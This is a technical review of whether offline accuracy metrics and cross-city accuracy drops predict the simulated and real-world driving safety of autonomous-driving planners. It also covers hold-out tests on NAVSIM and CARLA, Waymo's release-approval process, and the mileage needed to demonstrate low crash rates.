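Displacement error, which roughly doubled between Boston and Singapore, has the weakest record of tracking planners' driving quality in simulation. Wang and colleagues gathered published results for planners tested both offline and on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes, each with a difficult situation. For seven planners, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score, but the correlation calculated from their table is about −0.14. Seven planners are too few to establish much from either figure. The 95% interval around −0.14 runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.7, so the data are compatible with a strong relation or none.

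PDMS tracked the driving score far better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners, and even the low end of the 95% interval is about 0.5. Some of this correlation may reflect general progress in the field. The planners also differ in their sensors, training data and image networks, and one with a better image network could easily score higher on both benchmarks. Still, a score that checks whether a plan stays on the road and makes progress seems to be a better guide to driving quality in simulation than the plan's distance from a human's path.

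For safety, though, the parts of the score matter more than the total:

| Part of PDMS | Rank correlation with driving score | Range across the eight planners |
|---|---|---|
| Ego progress | 0.83 | 78.7 to 91.3 |
| Drivable-area compliance | 0.71 | 91.9 to 99.0 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 | 92.9 to 97.2 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.45 | 97.8 to 99.5 |

The collision score is the part of PDMS closest to a crash rate, but it predicted the driving score worst. One reason is that every planner avoided at-fault collisions in nearly all scenes, so their collision scores barely differed. Another is SafeDrive, which has the best collision score of the eight planners but only the fifth-best driving score. Without it, the correlation rises from 0.45 to about 0.67. Wang and colleagues also found that drivable-area compliance multiplied by progress, with no collision term, correlates with the driving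 score as strongly as the full PDMS does (0.90).

The definition of the driving score makes this less surprising. The score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. The penalty for hitting a pedestrian is 0.5, so a car that hits one and finishes its route gets 50 out of 100, which is more than the 45 given to a car that drives faultlessly for 45% of the route and then stops for good. The driving score is a reasonable measure of a research model's overall competence, but a high correlation with it does not imply a high correlation with crashes.

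SafeDrive beats another planner, VADv2, on all four parts of PDMS in the table, including progress, yet its driving score on Bench2Drive is 67 against VADv2's 76. Wang and colleagues think SafeDrive drives too cautiously and loses points for being slow. This is doubtful, because SafeDrive scores higher on progress and, by their own account, the version of Bench2Drive used for these results reports slow driving separately instead of deducting it from the driving score. Something the offline test doesn't measure probably explains the gap, though part of it could be noise, because the same planner's score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

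The closed-loop benchmark also has problems. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that Bench2Drive's default controller often ignores the planner's steering and aims the car at the next point on the route instead. In some scenarios it does this in more than half of all frames. When they switched this off and reran two well-known planners on ten routes, UniAD's driving score fell from 53 to 20, while VAD's stayed at 52. A car that used no sensor data, held a constant 5 metres per second and steered for the next route point scored 49.

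UniAD is one of the eight planners used to calculate the 0.90. It already had the lowest score on both benchmarks, so correcting its result would not change the ranking. However, nobody has published the same correction for the other seven. The override also hides whether a planner can recover from its own steering errors.

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) used a much larger sample of 82 versions of one planner. The versions differed in image network, sensors and length of training, and some had parts of their networks randomly disabled. Each drove the 36 routes that Schreier and colleagues had used. Two error measures that Codevilla and colleagues had recommended correlated with the driving score at only 0.22 and 0.56. PDMS, which did well in the comparison of eight planners, did worse here than a new measure that correlated at 0.69.

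The new measure gives more weight to errors where the network's predictions are uncertain. Aich and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by running the network several times with different parts switched off and measuring how much its outputs vary. They fitted the weights for combining several errors into one measure, which may make the result look better than it is. The idea might suit new cities, where predictions should be uncertain more often. But it would give little weight to high-confidence errors, which safeguards based on confidence also miss.

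They also tested the measures on small physical vehicles, first indoors with toy robots and dinosaurs crossing the path, then on a pedestrian plaza with a converted remote-controlled car. The new measure had the highest correlations indoors, but on the plaza a plain average of the steering and speed errors tracked the driving score better. These vehicles are very different from robotaxis, but the results do at least come from outside a simulator.

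The most encouraging result comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning A Technical Report*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of one design on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, changing only the size of the model and the amount of training. As they used more computing power, both the open-loop error and the number of failures in closed-loop simulation fell. They conclude that open-loop performance "can serve as a good proxy for closed loop".

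Their definition of failure makes this result less surprising. A model fails a 30-second scene if it causes a collision, or if it travels much farther or much less far than the human driver did. Two of the three conditions measure how well the model imitates a human, which is also what the open-loop error measures. The published trend counts all three together, so collisions may have fallen faster or slower than the total. Baniodeh and colleagues also adjusted the models to be about equally assertive, which removed a difference in driving style that a company would have to handle in practice.

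However, *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports a large gap between open-loop and closed-loop results, even in photorealistic simulators, for planners that generate paths by diffusion and similar methods, which are now common. *LaWanle* (2026) cites tests of safety-critical events in which good open-loop results did not carry over to closed loop.

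### Why the results conflict

Baniodeh and colleagues argue that earlier studies found weak correlations because they compared models that differed in design, size and training objective all at once. That can't be the whole explanation, because correlations were weak or moderate for Codevilla's 45 networks and Aich's 82 planners, which were variations on one basic design, but strong for Schreier's detectors, which had eight designs.

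How well offline accuracy tracks driving quality seems to depend on what researchers vary between models. A larger model with more training probably gets better at both copying the human driver and recovering from mistakes, so a test of one ability is a good guide to the other. But changing the cameras or the training examples can improve recovery without improving accuracy on the human's path. Two of Codevilla's networks had the same steering error in the unfamiliar town, but one completed 1 of 25 trips and the other completed 14.

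A move to a new city could resemble either kind of change. If unfamiliar streets make a model slightly worse at everything, the drop in its offline accuracy should predict its driving fairly well. If they mainly affect one ability, such as getting back into a narrow lane, its offline accuracy may barely change.

The choice of measure also explains some of the disagreement. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) say in *iPad* that about 75% of nuScenes scenes involve trivial straight driving, which lets a planner that uses no cameras or lidar get a very low displacement error. Displacement error also penalises safe plans that differ from the human driver's. Another survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), lists this among the structural reasons for the mismatch and describes scores like PDMS as proxy evidence that cannot replace closed-loop tests.

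Correlations also depend on how much the models differ. Across all eight rows of the forecasting table, the rank correlation between error on familiar datasets and the contingency planner's driving has a magnitude of about 0.7, but this falls to about 0.3 across the six learned models alone. In this experiment, offline error distinguishes perfect foresight from crude rules, but not one good model from another. Whether a drop in accuracy between cities matters may therefore depend on its size, so a loss of 7 centimetres is a different case from a doubling of error.

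Simulation results also depend on how the other traffic behaves. Bouzidi's simulations, like NAVSIM, replay the recorded motion of other road users, so a planner may not be penalized for cutting in sharply. Bench2Drive's simulated drivers do react, but they follow hand-written rules that may not capture how driving habits differ between cities.

All of these models also drive far worse than a robotaxi. The most successful of the eight planners fails 30% of its short Bench2Drive routes. Better detection clearly helps a car that crashes often, but it may matter less, or matter in different situations, once maps, other sensors and years of engineering have removed the common failures.

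### Comparing models and comparing cities

A more basic problem with using these correlations to forecast safety in a new city is that almost all of them compare different models on the same roads. A company entering a city has one driving stack and wants to know how it will do on different roads. Offline accuracy can correlate perfectly with driving quality across models even if it has no correlation with a single stack's driving quality across roads.

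The numbers in the next table are invented. Each cell gives an offline score out of 100, followed by collisions per 1,000 simulated miles.

| | Home city | City X | City Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack A | 60, 12 collisions | 50, 14 collisions | 40, 12 collisions |
| Stack B | 70, 8 collisions | 60, 10 collisions | 50, 8 collisions |
| Stack C | 80, 4 collisions | 70, 6 collisions | 60, 4 collisions |

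Within each city, stacks with higher offline scores have fewer collisions, and the correlation between score and collisions is −1. For any one stack, however, the correlation across the three cities is 0. Stack B, for example, loses twice as many points in City Y as in City X but has more collisions in City X. A researcher who tested the three stacks in only one city would miss this and conclude that offline accuracy is an excellent guide to safety.

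This could easily happen if most of the extra errors in City Y are harmless, like missing a distant parked car, and more of those in City X are dangerous. In every column of the table,

collisions = a − 0.4 × offline score

where a is 36 in the home city, 34 in City X and 28 in City Y. Comparing models in one city reveals the 0.4. Forecasting a fleet's safety in a new city also requires a, which depends on the roads, the other drivers and the kinds of error that the city produces. An engineer who knew only the home city would predict 12 collisions for stack B in City X and 16 in City Y. The true figures are 10 and 8.

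A drop in accuracy between cities can also be a good warning even when the correlation between models is weak. Suppose several planners are nearly tied at home and all get much worse in a city where traffic drives on the other side of the road. The correlation between models could be close to zero in both cities. Neither the weak results for displacement error nor the strong results for PDMS therefore show whether a drop between cities is dangerous.

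Codevilla and colleagues published both steering errors and the share of completed trips for two simulated towns. Their detailed table compares 15 distinct networks in the training town and in a new town with unfamiliar weather. All 15 had larger steering errors and completed fewer trips in the new town. The best network completed 96% of trips in the training town and 52% in the new town, where the worst completed none.

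The size of the drop was a much less reliable guide than its direction. If we measure each network's drop by how many times larger its error became, the rank correlation with the percentage points of completed trips it lost is about 0.5. If we instead subtract one error from the other, the correlation is only about 0.1. All 15 networks were also tested in the same new town, which may have been a harder place to drive. In that case, they would have done worse there even if they had trained in it.

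## Whether leaving a city out of training makes simulated driving worse

Codevilla's comparison could not separate the effect of an unfamiliar town from that of a difficult one, but a hold-out test can. Researchers train the same model twice, with and without a city's data, and score both versions in that city. The roads are the same for both, so the gap between their scores shows the effect of leaving out the data. In 2026, two teams ran this test with Pittsburgh and got opposite results.

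### Two results from Pittsburgh

Two studies removed Pittsburgh from the training data of planners tested on NAVSIM, whose recordings come from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) tested DrivoR, a camera-only planner that scores 64 candidate paths and picks the best. DrivoR's score on Pittsburgh scenes rose from 39.0 to 42.7, and the paper concluded that memorised locations were unlikely to be the main reason for the planner's good results. A few months later, *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) tested DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser (LTF), which both lost about 11 points on Pittsburgh scenes.

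| Planner | Test on Pittsburgh scenes | Trained with Pittsburgh | Trained without |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | NAVSIMv2, recorded and rendered scenes | 39.0 | 42.7 |
| DiffusionDrive | NAVSIMv1 | 85.8 | 75.0 |
| LTF | NAVSIMv1 | 79.4 | 68.8 |
| Ego-MLP | NAVSIMv1 | 55.4 | 52.1 |
| DiffusionDrive | NAVSIMv2, recorded scenes only | 68.3 | 48.9 |
| LTF | NAVSIMv2, recorded scenes only | 62.3 | 46.4 |

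Ego-MLP is a small network that receives only the car's own motion and route command, so it cannot recognise a place. Its score still fell by 3.3 points, which suggests that a few of the 11 points are unrelated to how Pittsburgh looks. In the other three cities, every planner's NAVSIMv1 score changed by less than a point.

The DrivoR figures come from NAVSIMv2, a newer version of the benchmark. The planner first plans from a recorded scene, as in the original. It then plans again from software-rendered images showing the view a few seconds later from nearby positions off the human driver's path. Both stages count towards an extended score, which adds penalties for driving against traffic and running red lights.

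Poh and colleagues stress this difference in scenes. In a recorded scene, the car starts where a human driver was, often on a path that training drives also followed, so a planner can benefit from having seen the place. Memory should help less once the car is off that path. But the recorded stage also counts towards DrivoR's score, and the other two planners' scores on that stage fell by about a quarter. For DrivoR to gain overall, it must either have avoided that loss or more than made up for it in the rendered scenes.

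In another of Poh's experiments, described below, DrivoR lost 9.1 points at places in Pittsburgh when its training no longer included drives through them. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that DrivoR relies less on memory than the other planners do.

Chance could explain DrivoR's rise, though probably not the whole disagreement. Löwens and colleagues give no margin of error, and Poh and colleagues count only 174 Pittsburgh scenes, from 19 drives, in the recorded stage of this test. On those scenes, the 95% interval for DiffusionDrive's loss runs from 12 to 29 points. With that much uncertainty, a rise of 3.7 could easily be chance, but chance is much less likely to hide the loss of a quarter of the score. The teams also may not have removed the same scenes. Löwens and colleagues say they kept about 80% of the training data, but Poh and colleagues removed every Pittsburgh scene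 and had 91% left.

The loss is the better-supported result. Poh and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive and LTF three times with Pittsburgh and three times without, and both planners showed a loss in all nine pairings of a run with Pittsburgh and a run without it. However, this loss applies to recorded scenes. Neither team scored DrivoR without Pittsburgh on recorded scenes alone, which would be the obvious way to settle the matter.

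### Unfamiliar streets or an unfamiliar city

Removing a city from the training data removes both its general features, such as lane widths and junction designs, and the particular streets used in the test. Losing those streets matters a great deal on NAVSIM, because 89.6% of the standard test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene.

Poh and colleagues therefore split the data again so that training and test scenes came from different parts of each city. All four cities stayed in the training data, but the overlap fell to 0.2%. They trained one version of each planner on the original split and another on the new split, then compared the two on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The version trained on the original split had usually trained on other drives down the same street.

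| Planner | PDMS, original split | PDMS, separate split | Scenes scoring zero | Average of the other scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4% → 10.6% | 92.5 → 91.1 |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1% → 15.1% | 92.1 → 90.9 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% → 5.5% | 95.7 → 95.0 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4% → 30.1% | 89.9 → 89.9 |

The three planners with sensors lost between 3.4 and 6.1 points. For DiffusionDrive, the number of complete failures, which score zero, nearly doubled, while scores in the other scenes barely changed. The additional failures account for about 4.8 of the 6.1 points it lost. This fits the argument that a modest average drop can hide serious failures concentrated in some scenes.

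A score of zero doesn't always mean a serious driving error. On one narrow street in Pittsburgh, two planners trained on the separate split steered a few decimetres farther left than the versions trained on the original split. This took them over the edge of the drivable area, and their scores fell from 98 to 0. Leaving the road accounts for 3.9 points of DiffusionDrive's loss and 2.9 of DrivoR's 3.4, and about half of DrivoR's loss comes from exits of less than half a metre. Collisions on the road account for about 1.4 points of loss each for DiffusionDrive and LTF, but did not add to DrivoR's loss.

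The losses occurred almost entirely on streets that the original training data had covered. Where a training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points. Elsewhere it lost 0.7, which is not clearly different from zero. DrivoR lost 4.0 points on the covered streets and 0.3 elsewhere. Training on the original split had improved the planners' performance on particular streets but not their driving in general.

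DiffusionDrive and LTF also draw a map of their surroundings, which shows how much they had memorised. After training on the original split, DiffusionDrive drew road outside every camera's view almost as accurately as visible road. Removing the map-drawing task from its training barely changed the gap between the splits, so it had memorised places even without that task.

The Pittsburgh results allow a rough comparison between leaving the test streets out of training and leaving out the whole city. The separate split has about as much Pittsburgh data as the original, but from different streets. On the Pittsburgh streets that only the original split covered, switching to the separate split lowered DiffusionDrive's score by 16.1 points and LTF's by 7.7. Removing the whole city lowered their scores by 10.8 and 10.6 points. The two tests use different scenes and the margins of error are wide,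 but leaving out the streets seems to lower scores about as much as leaving out the city.

If so, some reported cross-city drops are too large because the home score is too high. Suppose a planner scores 87 on familiar streets at home, 81 on unfamiliar streets at home and 76 in a new city. A benchmark that uses only familiar streets at home will show a drop of 11 points, but the planner loses 6 of those points on unfamiliar streets at home.

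The same may be true of the large drop from Boston to Singapore on nuScenes. When Poh and colleagues retrained SparseDrive on a separate split of that dataset, its planned-collision rate rose about tenfold, from 0.08% to 0.79%, even though both cities were still in the training data. Its displacement error rose by only 25%, whereas it roughly doubled between the two cities.

This is mostly good news for a company that drives a new city's streets before launch and trains on the recordings, because its models will then drive on streets they were trained on. But memorised streets go out of date, just as stored maps do. In some scenes, the planners trained on the original split reproduced the map labels for a place even where the cameras showed something different. Such errors are harder to fix than errors in a stored map, because engineers can't easily find and correct a street that a network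 has memorised.

### Driving without seeing the traffic

Löwens and colleagues also tested how much a planner's score depends on seeing the traffic. They ran DrivoR's image network over the training drives and stored its outputs with the car's position and heading. They then retrained the planner to use these stored outputs instead of live camera images. At test time, it received up to ten outputs from within 20 metres of the car, with at most one from each training drive. Most came from several weeks before or after the test scene, so they could show that there was a pedestrian crossing but not whether anyone was on it.

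Another version used a detailed lane map instead of cameras. Every version also received the car's speed and a route command, and on NAVSIM, its acceleration.

| What the planner receives | NAVSIMv1 | NAVSIMv2 | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live cameras | 93.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Stored memories | 91.1 | 45.0 | 34.7 |
| Lane map | 86.6 | 40.8 | not tested |
| None of these | 72.9 | 28.3 | 11.6 |

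On NAVSIMv1, a planner that could not see any other road user scored 98.3 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, against 99.0 with cameras. It did this partly by driving more slowly, especially in places that are often crowded. The car's starting speed and acceleration also show whether the human driver had already begun to brake, and the planner can often avoid a collision over four seconds by continuing in the same way.

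Every Bench2Drive route starts with the car standing still, so there is no such hint. The routes also last much longer, and the other vehicles react. Among the larger groups of routes, the driving score fell most on those with pedestrians and cyclists, from 64.5 with cameras to 28.2 with memories.

The contrast could come from the simulators rather than from the need to react, but Löwens and colleagues make a more direct comparison, using 14 NAVSIM scenes recreated in the photorealistic simulator RealEngine. When the planner made a single plan, it scored 87.1 with memories and 86.6 with cameras. When it kept replanning in closed loop, it scored 72.3 with memories and 88.2 with cameras. In tests that placed extra road users in the car's way, it scored 28.1 with memories and 53.8 with cameras.

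A closed loop doesn't help much if there is little to react to. On HUGSIM, another photorealistic simulator, the routes taken from nuScenes were mostly straight, and memories scored 32.2, compared with 36.4 for cameras.

The lane map recovered about two-thirds of the points that live cameras add on NAVSIM. A robotaxi with a current map of its new city would therefore have much of the information that raises NAVSIM scores. Memories recovered even more, perhaps because they also contain hints about how busy a place usually is.

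In this comparison, seeing the current traffic adds 2.6 points on NAVSIMv1 and 1.7 on NAVSIMv2. A planner trained without Pittsburgh might therefore react much more slowly to the city's cyclists and still score almost the same, so DrivoR's stable score is very weak evidence that its reactions transfer. The 11-point losses are not good evidence that reactions fail to transfer, because a planner can lose that much by misjudging where the road goes.

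Planning scores on nuScenes may be similarly insensitive. In the Boston test from *CityGen*, leaving Boston out of the training data cut average precision for detection by 38% (from 16.5 to 10.2 out of 100) and a measure of map accuracy by 43%. The planner's displacement error rose by only 20% (from 0.87 to 1.05 metres) and its planned-collision rate by only 18% (from 0.373% to 0.442%).

The three tasks used three different models, so the planner wasn't relying on the detector that did so badly, and its results don't show that planners tolerate poor perception well. After extra training on synthetic images in the style of Boston, the Singapore planner had a planned-collision rate of 0.350%, lower than that of the planner trained on real Boston data. Synthetic images are unlikely to be better than real ones, so the measure is probably too noisy or too easy to show whether perception errors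 matter.

*RoCA* measures how much local recordings help. Fine-tuning SparseDrive on the new city's data cut its planned-collision rate from 0.174% to 0.114% when it moved from Boston to Singapore, and from 0.241% to 0.122% in the other direction. Ordinary fine-tuning on a random 5% of the Singapore recordings left the rate at 0.198%, slightly worse than no fine-tuning. Differences this small again amount to only a handful of plans, so displacement error is a clearer measure. It fell from 0.90 to 0.54 metres with all the Singapore recordings, but only to 0.89 with 5% of them.

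### New streets and new events in CARLA

Closed-loop tests can show whether a planner's reactions transfer to new places. Löwens and colleagues ran one on Bench2Drive, removing two of its 12 simulated towns from DrivoR's training data and testing the planner on routes in those towns. With the towns left out, the share of routes it completed without a serious error rose from 24.1% to 27.7%, and its driving score rose from 61.0 to 61.2. The first increase amounts to only about two of 55 routes, so leaving the towns out made no clear difference.

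However, only the streets were new to DrivoR in the towns left out of its training. Bench2Drive uses the same kinds of scripted event throughout, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping out, and DrivoR had trained on those events in the other towns. It also failed about three-quarters of the routes even when its training included the towns, so its success rate had less room to drop.

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) instead changed the event and kept the location and traffic the same. They built 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. One route in each pair contains a standard event and the other an altered version, such as an animal crossing instead of a pedestrian, or hay bales blocking the whole road. Because only the event differs, a harder street cannot explain a worse result on the altered route.

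All seven learned planners did worse on the altered routes. Their success rates fell by an average of 22.8%, and SimLingo completed 79% of the standard routes but only 55% of the altered ones. The altered routes could be completed, since a rule-based driver finished 95% of them, compared with 97% of the standard routes. That driver knew every object's true position, and the researchers had extended it to handle the new events.

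The worst results came from events that required unfamiliar behaviour, such as stopping and waiting at a fully blocked road. On these events, a combined measure of driving score and success fell by an average of 54% for the four strongest planners. When a wall blocked the road, usually one printed with a picture of a road, all four failed, including one that had lidar.

Unfamiliar events seem to worsen simulated driving far more than unfamiliar streets do, though the comparison is loose because the two experiments used different planners. A real new city has some of both. The CARLA results are reassuring if Atlanta's traffic mostly produces the same events as Phoenix's on different streets, but much less so for a city with, say, three-wheeled delivery vehicles or pedestrians who routinely walk in the road.

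### Practising in a simulated copy of the new city

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* reports closed-loop transfer between real cities. The researchers trained one planner to copy human drivers in Boston and another to copy those in Singapore, each from 3,200 recorded scenes. They tested both planners in nine-second simulations built from recordings in the two cities. Copies of the same planner controlled every moving vehicle, and a vehicle succeeded if it came within 2 metres of its goal.

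| Trained in | Success in Boston | Success in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55.8% | 42.3% |
| Singapore | 36.7% | 55.5% |

In each column, both planners drive on the same roads, so the gap can't come from one city being harder. Training in the other city lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points in Boston and 13 in Singapore. Driving on the other side of the road seems to explain little of this drop. When the researchers mirrored the Singapore map so that traffic kept right, the Boston planner's success rate rose only to 44.0%.

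The researchers then adapted the planners with a method called NOMAD, which uses a map of the new city, its speed limits and a rough estimate of traffic density, but no recordings of local drivers' paths. NOMAD places copies of the planner on the map and trains them in simulation. Each copy gains one point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 points for a collision or for leaving the road. A further penalty helps keep the planner close to the human driving it originally learned.

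| Outcome | Boston to Singapore, before | After | Singapore to Boston, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 42.3% | 92.3% | 36.7% | 86.4% |
| Failed and left the road | 36.0% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 2.4% |
| Failed and had a collision | 3.9% | 0.7% | 11.2% | 2.6% |
| Ran out of time only | 20.5% | 6.5% | 33.3% | 9.7% |

Some vehicles both left the road and had a collision, so they appear in two rows. When the Singapore planner was adapted using a map of Pittsburgh, the selected versions reached their goals 80% to 86% of the time, again much more often than the unadapted planner.

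Most of this improvement came from practice that would have helped a local planner too. A planner trained on Singapore recordings succeeded only 55.5% of the time in Singapore, so the cross-city drop accounts for about 13 of the 50 points that the Boston planner gained there. A Singapore-trained planner given the same amount of practice did only slightly better than the adapted Boston planner, so practice removed most of the disadvantage of having learned in a different city.

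Planners that practised only in Boston improved somewhat in Singapore, but levelled off at a much lower success rate than those that practised on the Singapore map. All the planners received the positions of nearby lanes and road edges, yet before adaptation the Boston planner left the road in more than a third of its Singapore trips. A prior map may therefore help a learned planner less than it seems to on NAVSIM, unless the planner has practised on similar roads. These planners were weak, though, and failed almost half the time even in the city they were trained in.

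The method cannot teach local driving habits, such as how Singapore drivers merge or give way, because the other vehicles in the practice scenes are copies of a planner that learned from Boston drivers. In another test, the other vehicles repeated the recorded motion of real local drivers. The adapted planners succeeded less often than before but still did far better than the unadapted ones. Some of the decline may have occurred because the recorded cars could not give way.

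Even after adaptation, the planners were far from safe. In Boston, 2.6% of nine-second trips failed and involved a collision, or about one every six minutes of driving. The true collision rate may be higher, because a vehicle drives on after a collision and counts as a success if it still reaches its goal. The simulator also supplies the positions of other vehicles, so the experiment leaves out any loss of detection accuracy in the new city.

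## What local validation can find before driverless service starts

The planners that practised in a simulated copy of a new city still collided every few minutes. Robotaxi companies start with much better software and can also drive the real streets for months with a specialist at the wheel. This testing is a good way to find frequent faults, but it is poor evidence that injury crashes will be rare, because showing that takes millions of miles.

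### From the first mapping runs to public rides

In Denver, Waymo took about ten months to go from the start of testing to announcing driverless rides for its own employees. Its cars arrived in September 2025 to test and to record the streets in 3D (The Colorado Sun, 2026). Waymo also drove in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York to prepare the software for winter (Quartz, 2026). It announced the employee rides in July 2026, and a spokeswoman told The Colorado Sun (2026) that public service would follow "later this year".

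The last stage seems to have become shorter. In San Francisco, Waymo (2022) announced driverless rides for employees in March 2022, and the state approved paid driverless rides for the public 17 months later, in August 2023. In Dallas, driverless operation was due to start within weeks of November 2025, and Waymo (2026) opened the service to everyone in August 2026. This comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because Waymo spent eight of the 17 months in San Francisco waiting for the state's decision.

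The number of miles driven in local testing matters more than the dates. Waymo drove more than 2.7 million autonomous miles in San Francisco in 2021 with specialists at the wheel, after simulation and closed-course tests (Waymo, 2022). It was also introducing a new generation of sensors and a new vehicle at the time, so a later city may well need fewer miles.

The employee-only stage is the first in which nobody in the car can correct a mistake, but it tests only the software installed at the time. Wessling reports in *Waymo gives its first rides in Atlanta with employee-only service* (2025) that Atlanta's employee rides began in January 2025. If Waymo is right that an August software release caused the school-bus failures there, testing in January could not have found the fault.

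A company that relies less on detailed maps, as Wayve does, can shorten the mapping stage. Japan's delegates made this point about end-to-end systems in a paper for a UN working group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation. They also warned that engineers may struggle to work out why such a system made a mistake. That makes local testing less useful, because engineers who find a mistake may have to retrain the model and then check that the retraining hasn't made it worse elsewhere.

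### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Waymo approves a particular combination of software, vehicle, locations and fleet size. Waymo (2023) says it reassesses the risk when it starts driving in a new city. The company described the safety case behind these decisions in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) and its approval guidelines in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025).

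The guidelines list twelve criteria. Some concern process, such as whether engineers have dealt with every serious bug. Four of the others bear directly on a new city:

- **Predicted collision risk.** Engineers predict the release's collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compare them with a human benchmark.
- **Collision avoidance.** In tests where another road user creates the danger, the software competes with a model of a sober human who is already looking at the hazard.
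- **Rules of the road.** Engineers turn the applicable traffic rules into requirements they can test. For the most important ones, they also estimate how often the car breaks the rule per mile or obeys it per encounter.
- **High-severity situations.** Engineers test the software in situations that could cause serious injury, and track how often they discover new ones.

None of the twelve criteria is an accuracy score for perception or prediction. One covers component errors indirectly, by requiring engineers to analyse how parts of the system could fail and to set a risk target for each hazard. Waymo's reviewers also receive a "hillclimbing report", a set of frequently measured indicators that show whether a new release has improved as expected. Detection accuracy would fit in that report, though Favarò and colleagues don't list its contents. A drop in accuracy in a new city could therefore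 prompt an investigation, but Waymo has published no rule under which it would block a launch.

The owner of each method writes a report on the release. A committee of senior leaders uses the reports to make a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board can also limit how many miles the fleet drives in each city. If it can't tell whether the injury-crash rate in a new city will be 0.5 or 5 per million miles, a limit of 100,000 miles keeps the expected number of injury crashes between 0.05 and 0.5 while the company finds out.

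Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets because, they say, industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. The board also combines the twelve results by judgement, not by formula. So an outsider with every test result still wouldn't know whether the release should have passed. According to CleanTechnica (2025), the inspection company TÜV SÜD has audited Waymo's safety-case and remote-assistance programmes. This gives some assurance that the process exists and that Waymo follows it, but it doesn't give the public a predicted crash rate for Denver. A predicted rate would be far more useful, because anyone could later compare it with the actual rate.

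### How many miles it takes

Suppose a fleet's true rate is λ injury crashes per million miles, and crashes occur independently. The chance that it drives N million miles without one is

P(no injury crashes) = e^(−λN)

This chance falls to 5% when λN is about 3. If a fleet drives N million miles without an injury crash, the 95% upper bound on its rate is therefore about 3/N per million miles. To show a rate below one per million miles at that confidence level, the fleet needs about 3 million miles without an injury crash.

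Most good fleets would fail that test. A fleet that matched Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would average two in 3 million miles, and would have only a 13% chance of having none. The company could allow for some crashes, but then it would need more miles. It would have to drive about 24 million miles for a 50% chance of showing that a true rate of 0.67 is below 1.

Other targets are easier, depending on how badly the local humans drive.

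| Rate to rule out, per million miles | Injury-free miles needed | Chance that a fleet with a true rate of 0.67 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 6.71 (human drivers in San Francisco) | 0.45 million | 74% |
| 3.77 (human drivers, Waymo's average benchmark) | 0.8 million | 59% |
| 1.95 (human drivers in Phoenix) | 1.5 million | 36% |
| 1 | 3 million | 13% |
| 0.67 (Waymo's overall rate) | 4.5 million | 5% |

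A cross-city drop is most directly relevant to the last row, which compares the fleet with its own record elsewhere. That comparison is also the hardest to settle before launch. Severe crashes are even harder to assess. A fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without a crash causing serious injury or death just to show that its rate of such crashes is no higher than that of human drivers (0.21 per million miles).

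These figures also apply only if nobody intervenes. On most miles before launch, a specialist is at the wheel and will prevent some of the crashes that the company is trying to count.

Finding a fault takes far fewer miles than proving there are none. A fault that appears once every 10,000 miles has a 92% chance of appearing during 25,000 miles of testing. For a fault that appears once in a million miles, the chance is only 2.5%. Over the 2.7 million miles in San Francisco, that rarer fault would have had a 93% chance of appearing, but one that appears once in 100 million miles would have had only a 3% chance. Someone also has to notice the fault, which is harder when the car breaks an unfamiliar local rule than when it mounts the kerb.

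### Takeovers, near misses and simulated crashes

Injury crashes are rare, so companies look for evidence that accumulates faster. Waymo's predicted collision rate combines real collisions, near misses and simulated collisions.

Many simulated collisions come from moments when a safety driver took control and engineers later simulated what the car would have done otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) counted 47 collisions and minor contacts in 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, and 29 of them happened only in simulation. Most of the count therefore depended on assumptions about what other road users would have done. If drivers in a new city brake later than the simulator assumes, it will record some crashes as near misses.

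Takeovers can reveal failures missing from the car's own logs, because a specialist can see a cyclist whom every sensor has missed. Supervised driving is therefore one of the few ways to discover cases where redundant sensors all miss the same thing. However, the raw number of takeovers is a poor measure of safety, because specialists may take over when nothing would have happened and may do so less often as they come to trust the car.

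Near misses can be recorded even when the safety driver doesn't take over. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of two indicators to the UN working group, using a dataset of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports a score of 0.883 for the distance to the vehicle ahead and 0.832 for time to collision. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous on that indicator than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, so guessing would score 0.5.

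Both indicators clearly carry information, but telling a crash from normal driving is easier than forecasting a crash rate. A forecast needs one more number:

injury crashes per mile = near misses per mile × share of near misses that become injury crashes

Suppose one near miss in 100 becomes an injury crash. A fleet with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would then have about 20 near misses in 300,000 miles. If its rate doubled in a new city, it would have about 40, and the company would probably notice. The expected number of injury crashes over the same distance would rise only from 0.2 to 0.4, which would be much harder to detect.

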